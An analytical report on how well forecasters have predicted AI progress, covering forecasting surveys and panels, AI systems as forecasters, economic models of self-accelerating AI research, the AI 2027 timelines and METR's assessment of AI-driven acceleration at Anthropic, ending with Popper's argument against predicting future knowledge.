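Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions favoured simple rules because they concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation and probably beat the no-change rule, though not trend extrapolation.

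### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were mostly newcomers to the field who expected rapid progress. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, more than a decade before the date in the latest AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI analysed their forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

On five benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecasts were mostly accurate. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, where the forecast was 62% and the actual result was 82%. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their systems look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix reported faults in software, the forecast of 88% was too high.

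The most impressive forecast was partly luck. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically about 30% too low and those made afterwards about 10% too high, and these errors happened to cancel out in the median.

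Respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. Epoch AI calculates that if respondents had started from the correct value, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, so the outdated starting value explains only a small part of the error.

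Respondents also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the true share. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that models could give real help to people with little training.

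About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. The 81% is weak evidence of good calibration because respondents all answered the same five questions, so one surprising result would have made most of the ranges for that benchmark wrong.

### LEAP and the misreported 23%

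The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people over several years. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its experts were very divided over whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and their median forecast was 60%. In the first rounds they also expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

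The most quoted early result was misreported. In November 2025 the institute said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), the institute had instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030.

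The share of votes a panelist expects a scenario to receive can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out. The critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left no suitable answer for people who expected little progress.

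In spring 2026 the panel gave its first dates for AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median probability of that was 80% in both groups. The typical expert therefore saw about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Judging by the experts' other answers, that chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

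The same round repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants changed their answer by a point or less, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. One repetition can't show whether experts update too slowly, but further rounds could.

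Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had together solved three of the fifteen, though no model had solved more than one.

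In October 2026, Todd scored the early results of the panel's forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which made him more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by December 2027. His revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. In two of his five forecasts, the outcome fell outside his range, and both times AI progressed faster than he had predicted.

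Todd blames part of his error on assuming that scores rise by a constant number of percentage points. He had expected a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by one from 10% to 12%, but steady progress would more likely mean a rise from 10% to 20%. His correction works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.

### Forecasts and outcomes compared

In the table, S stands for superforecasters and E for experts. The last column shows whether the forecasters expected too much change or too little.

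| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too little |
| 2021 contest | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too little |
| 2021 contest | Video benchmark, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too little |
| 2021 contest | Altered pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too much |
| 2022 tournament | Scores reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 7–20% chance (S), 21–44% (E) | Happened | Too little |
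| 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (S), 8.6% (E) | Happened | Too little |
| 2022 tournament | Cost of green hydrogen per kg, 2024 | $4.50 (S), $3.50 (E) | $7.50 | Too much |
| 2022 tournament | Tonnes of CO₂ captured from air, 2024 | 320,000 (S), 600,000 (E) | 10,000 | Too much |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
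| AI Digest survey | Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too little |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest survey | Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
| AI Digest survey | Americans most worried about technology | 2% | 0.6% | Too much |
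| LEAP | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% (E) | At least 33% | Too little |
| LEAP | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (S), 3.4 (E) | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too little |
| LEAP | Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Too little |
| LEAP | Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (S) | $100 billion by July | Too little so far |

In the thirteen rows about what AI can do, forecasters underestimated it in nine, overestimated it in two, and were about right in two. If the eleven misses were independent and equally likely to go either way, nine or more would be underestimates only about 3% of the time.

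The results in the table are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise together, perhaps because a single underlying ability drives them all, and MATH and MMLU each appear twice in the table. If we count each forecasting exercise once, all four tended to predict too little progress, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. But the four exercises aren't fully independent either, because the same few companies produced most of the progress by spending more on the same kind of model.

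In the tournament, the chance that forecasters gave to all four AI outcomes happening depends heavily on whether the outcomes are independent. If they are, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a joint chance of about one in 32,000. If the outcomes always occur together or not at all, the joint chance is that of the least likely one, about one in 43. For the experts, the figures are one in 500 and one in 12. Superforecasters who gave the outcomes a one in 43 chance may have been unlucky, but a chance of one in 32,000 would mean that their picture of AI was badly wrong. The true figure lies between the two, probably nearer to one in 43.

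The questions also focused on popular tests, where progress may be faster than on abilities that nobody measures. Developers try hardest to improve the scores that people watch. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people have the job of raising the score. The organisers of the 2025 survey also chose benchmarks that would matter if AI were about to automate its own development. Forecasters knew all this and could have allowed for it, so it doesn't excuse forecasts that were too low.

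LEAP's early results are biased because its forecasts for the end of 2026 can so far only have been proved too low. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is partly based on questions like these. The 2025 survey is fairer because all its questions had the same closing date. Its results are more mixed.

Percentages also exaggerate some errors. A benchmark score often stays near zero for years and then climbs most of the way to 100% in two or three, so a small error about when the climb will start becomes a large error about the score. Measured in time, the 2021 forecasts for MATH were three years late, Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than three years late, and the median LEAP expert's forecast for the hard programming problems was five years late. These errors are substantial but much smaller than the gap between the experts' dates for AGI.

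### Capabilities, money and the wider economy

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. These forecasts deserve only modest credit, since a country's output and employment seldom change much in a year or two and the no-change rule would have done equally well.

Revenue complicates the pattern in which forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but judged its effects correctly. Even AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People buy a product long before it shows up in national statistics, and $100 billion is small compared with the American economy. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated how fast AI would spread and still been right about its effect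 on total output so far.

People who make bold public predictions have instead expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent claims by September 2026. AI won Olympiad gold by the predicted date, but the other four predictions set dates that were too early, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. Five selected claims are weak evidence, but Todd also found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

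Tournament forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Their underestimates since then may reflect a real acceleration that began after those questions closed.

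### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on questions settled by 2025 and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn. Similarly, respondents to the 2025 survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better or worse at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected it later.

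A weak link could still exist, because short-run accuracy is partly luck. If R is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting skill, the correlation that researchers observe is on average

r(observed) = r(true)·√R

If R is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and long-run views would show up as 0.1. Researchers would probably miss it, because with 169 people chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.25, which would be hard to miss. The tournament is therefore evidence against a strong link, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. Only a few of its settled questions concerned AI.

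Forecasts of benchmark scores may also have little connection to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise and still predict a distant date, because the disagreement is over how much high scores mean, which further results on the same benchmarks would not settle.

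The long-run forecasts from the 2022 tournament also have weaknesses. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and the median AI expert by 2046. Only nine AI experts answered that question, and both groups finished before ChatGPT's release. To count as advanced AI, a system had to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old video game quickly, which is much less than doing every human job.

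Superforecasters later gave only a 13% chance that AI would fully substitute for human labour by 2070. They also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability cannot be lower than the first, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. AI experts were even less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. People who give such answers probably haven't formed a stable view, even if their forecasts for the next year are accurate.

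The evidence for superforecasters' skill also covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The year 2047 is much further away than 300 days.

The tournament's next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and AI experts at 9%. The outcome will distinguish the two groups' accuracy more clearly than most benchmark questions could, though it depends on one person's judgement.

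### AI systems as forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recorded the disagreement in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, when they updated ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems and people forecast real events. Cowen's forecast was much closer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

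ForecastBench has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions are generated by a program and are about figures such as share prices or page views. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often require judgement about a single event. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

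The institute's statistical test could not distinguish Cassi's overall accuracy from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the tested direction would appear 41% of the time, so the result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

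Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked mostly alone and seldom revised their answers, whereas they normally work and revise in teams. It also questioned whether the AI systems were forecasting. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to, so their accuracy may have come from the people who set those prices.

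The company's own counterexample is weaker. Before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of an interest-rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was a little over 90% and an AI system's was at one point slightly below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.01 better than that of a 90% forecast, and one such meeting is little evidence of who forecasts better.

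Contests held since have mostly supported the institute. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had warned that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a stricter contest between ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in the summer of 2026. The 2026 lead was far too small to be significant, although four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

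Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than any other group in the 2022 tournament, so matching them is a lower standard on that subject than on elections or interest rates. Questions that close within months also don't test whether a system can foresee a change decades away. People preparing for such a change would also want conditional forecasts, such as how fast science would advance if AI did most of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and its researchers think the systems still trail the best superforecasters on the conditional ones.

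## Models of self-accelerating AI research

If AI systems did most AI research, the speed of progress would depend on a feedback loop. Researchers write code and run experiments to find ways to train a better model. That model takes over some of this work, so the same staff get through more research and the next model arrives sooner. The next model then takes over still more of the work. Rodriguez describes this cycle, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. AI research would lead to the intelligence explosion Good described only if the help from better AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

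### The research equation

Economists who study innovation describe this process with the equation

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of computers. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a fixed staff, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

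As long as people do the research, research effort L grows only as fast as companies can hire. In the long run, software efficiency A then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same computers do more research, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves, and the formula gives hyperbolic growth, with A becoming infinite at a finite time. If λ/β is below 1, growth slows. This is Yudkowsky's condition for a runaway, stated for doublings instead of single improvements.

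The table keeps λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

| Doubling | β = 0.3 (λ/β = 2) | β = 0.6 (λ/β = 1) | β = 0.9 (λ/β = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

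Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. With a ratio of 2, they take less than five years, and the formula's result becomes infinite eight months later. With a ratio of 0.67, they take a generation. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee runaway growth.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers have estimated λ/β by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether a runaway would occur. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew heavily on these estimates in 2025 when they argued that a runaway driven by software alone was plausible.

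In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If all values in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that the ratio is above 1. Their model also includes the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, and a limit on how efficient software can become. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

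These probabilities reflect the authors' judgement about the range at least as much as the data. Chess programs and image classifiers may be poor guides to systems that do research. The computing power available for experiments also rose along with the number of researchers, so it may account for some of the progress attributed to researchers in all the historical estimates.

### The computing bottleneck

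Many AI researchers doubt that a flood of automated colleagues would help much, because someone who has an idea for a better training method must run it to find out whether it works. If experiments already take up all the computers, a million more researchers would mostly wait in a queue. Economists represent this by replacing L with a combination of labour and computing power, K:

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

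R is the effective research input, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can substitute for computing. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. Suppose computing, K, stays at 1 while labour, L, grows without limit. R can at most double if ρ is −1 and can rise up to 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, but it has no upper limit if ρ is zero or higher. Where R is limited, research may still speed up greatly for a while, but additional AI labour eventually adds almost nothing.

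People who expect runaway acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, catch mistakes before wasting a training run, and test methods on small models first. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. However, some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, which keep growing, the savings may disappear.

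In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure ρ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could readily replace computing power. When they assumed instead that experiments must keep pace with the size of the leading models, computing power became a tight limit. The data fit either side of the dispute, depending on an assumption about experiments that outsiders can't check.

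Even with runaway progress in software, some processes outside it would remain slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises Anthropic's view that no amount of intelligence can quickly show what a drug does over decades of use.

### AI 2027 and the shape of its curve

The best-known forecast built on the feedback loop is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its AI systems then speed up research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The scenario describes one path its authors considered likely, and Kokotajlo's own median forecast at publication was 2028.

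The group first forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until AI could do very long programming tasks. They checked the result by estimating how long it would take to close the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. They then estimated how much faster research would go at each milestone, and arrived at 5 times faster with the superhuman coder and 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher. A step that would take people five years would take one year at the first speed and about ten weeks at the second.

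In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal sharply criticized the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In one version of the time-horizon curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, so the starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. An AI system that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches ten working years in 37 months, and one that starts at a single second, 900 times lower, gets there only five months later. With ordinary exponential growth, the lower start would add 44 months.

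The authors gave this curve a little under half the weight. They gave much of the rest to exponential growth, but in their model AI also sped up research, which bent that curve upwards too. The criticism doesn't refute the early date, because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such a system is possible, the curve must bend upwards at some point. But this doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the 10% was a guess.

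Past data give some support to the idea that AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted straight lines and hyperbolic curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, so it may be a one-off gain.

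### Later dates, then earlier ones

During 2025, progress fell short of the fastest expectations. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much. He had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. At the end of the year, the AI 2027 group published a new model and forecast dates two to three years later than before. Kokotajlo's median became late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder.

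Three months later the median was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons, including new models that had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered from three years to one the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. The second change alone brings the date forward by six months on a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time. That change reflects his opinion of what the milestone requires, which no measurement could have settled.

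By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of their method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

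This date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but this is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April survey. If the other two numbers stay the same, the date is spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4.

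The group also extrapolated revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Revenue can also mislead. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rate therefore rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

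In the same update, Lifland and colleagues graded AI 2027 and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Coding had become automated early in 2026, much as the scenario described, but China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and public concern about AI had grown less than expected. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This is a good result so far for a forecast that critics had called badly built, but the scenario's boldest claims concern the months after coding is automated.

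The group's members also have a good short-term record. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 forecasters and two colleagues ranked 10th and 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each of the three did worst on a benchmark whose progress he had overestimated.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

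METR's main evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. The index's slope has increased 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times.

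The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. An outsider with only public data therefore could not have told a one-off gain from a lasting acceleration.

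METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power does not explain the change. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, and readers can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up research but said that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

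Staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, where employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) had criticised the small sample and the wording of a similar survey. But a 12-fold gain in individual productivity and a doubling of overall progress could both be true if computing power limits research. With ρ at −1 and computing power held constant, 12 times as much labour raises the research input only 1.8-fold. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

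Anthropic also publishes a measure of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do, using a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously in none of it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the measure, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to judge AI's own work.

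### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI 2027 group changed its dates within a week. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

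| Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 (scenario) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) |

In August, the speed-up from AI was the measure furthest behind the scenario, but after one report it was the furthest ahead. Some of that change is real progress, but much of it must come from better information about what was already happening inside Anthropic. The forecast is therefore sensitive to METR's figure, which could be as low as 1.3. Naam compared the scenario with real work at OpenAI and thinks reality is falling further behind.

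Others drew similar conclusions more cautiously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that people who sharply revised their forecast dates should have done so earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

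Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration, which is met when progress runs, or is likely to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August risk report put its models below the threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed it in July. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

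### Telling a boost from a runaway

A doubling in the pace of research does not show that λ/β is above 1, because progress speeds up at any ratio while AI is taking over more tasks and so raising effective research labour. The ratio determines whether progress keeps accelerating after that.

Suppose automation has doubled the pace and research labour then grows in proportion to software quality, with λ at 0.6 as in the earlier table. After one further doubling of the software, the pace is 2.5 times the historical rate if λ/β is 2, and 1.6 times if λ/β is 0.67. Both figures lie within the range that METR considers possible today, so a measurement of similar precision would be too imprecise to distinguish them. After three doublings the figures are 3.7 and 1.1, and the difference would be hard to miss. In the runaway case, where λ/β is 2, those three doublings take about 15 months, and the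 pace given by the formula becomes infinite 17 months later. An evaluator with full access would therefore get some warning, but only after nearly half of those roughly 32 months had passed.

A steady rise in the share of research that AI leads could produce modest gains in speed for years before a sudden one. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. The pace therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that still need people. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that automation is spreading quickly, but not how hard the remaining tasks are.

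Estimating λ/β directly for today's AI research would require several years of a company's records on staff, computing power and gains in software efficiency. METR saw all three kinds of data at Anthropic, but the company kept the details out of the public report because they might help competitors go faster.

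## Arguments over whether a threshold can be seen in advance

Some philosophers and forecasters argue that nobody can see a threshold such as runaway research coming, however good a company's records are. They rule out different things. A forecaster might be unable to name the date, might name it correctly but not know what follows, or might be right about both and convince nobody.

### Popper on future knowledge

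The philosopher Karl Popper made the most general argument of this kind. He aimed it at historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, as in Marxism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, quotes the outline he published in 1957, which has three main steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
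3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

A singularity would be an extreme case, because new knowledge would cause almost all of it. Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, since anyone who anticipated tomorrow's knowledge today would already have it. In the post's example, a person in 1957 with a clear idea of how the internet would work would have made that idea part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also argued formally that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

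The second step of Popper's argument is sound for the content of a discovery but not for its date. Nobody knew the full human sequence when the Human Genome Project began in 1990, but its planners had a method and could estimate how much work remained. They set a target of 2005, and the project finished in 2003. How far Popper's argument applies to human-level AI depends on whether developers still need an unknown idea or only more of what they already do, which is similar to Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between new insights and steady work.

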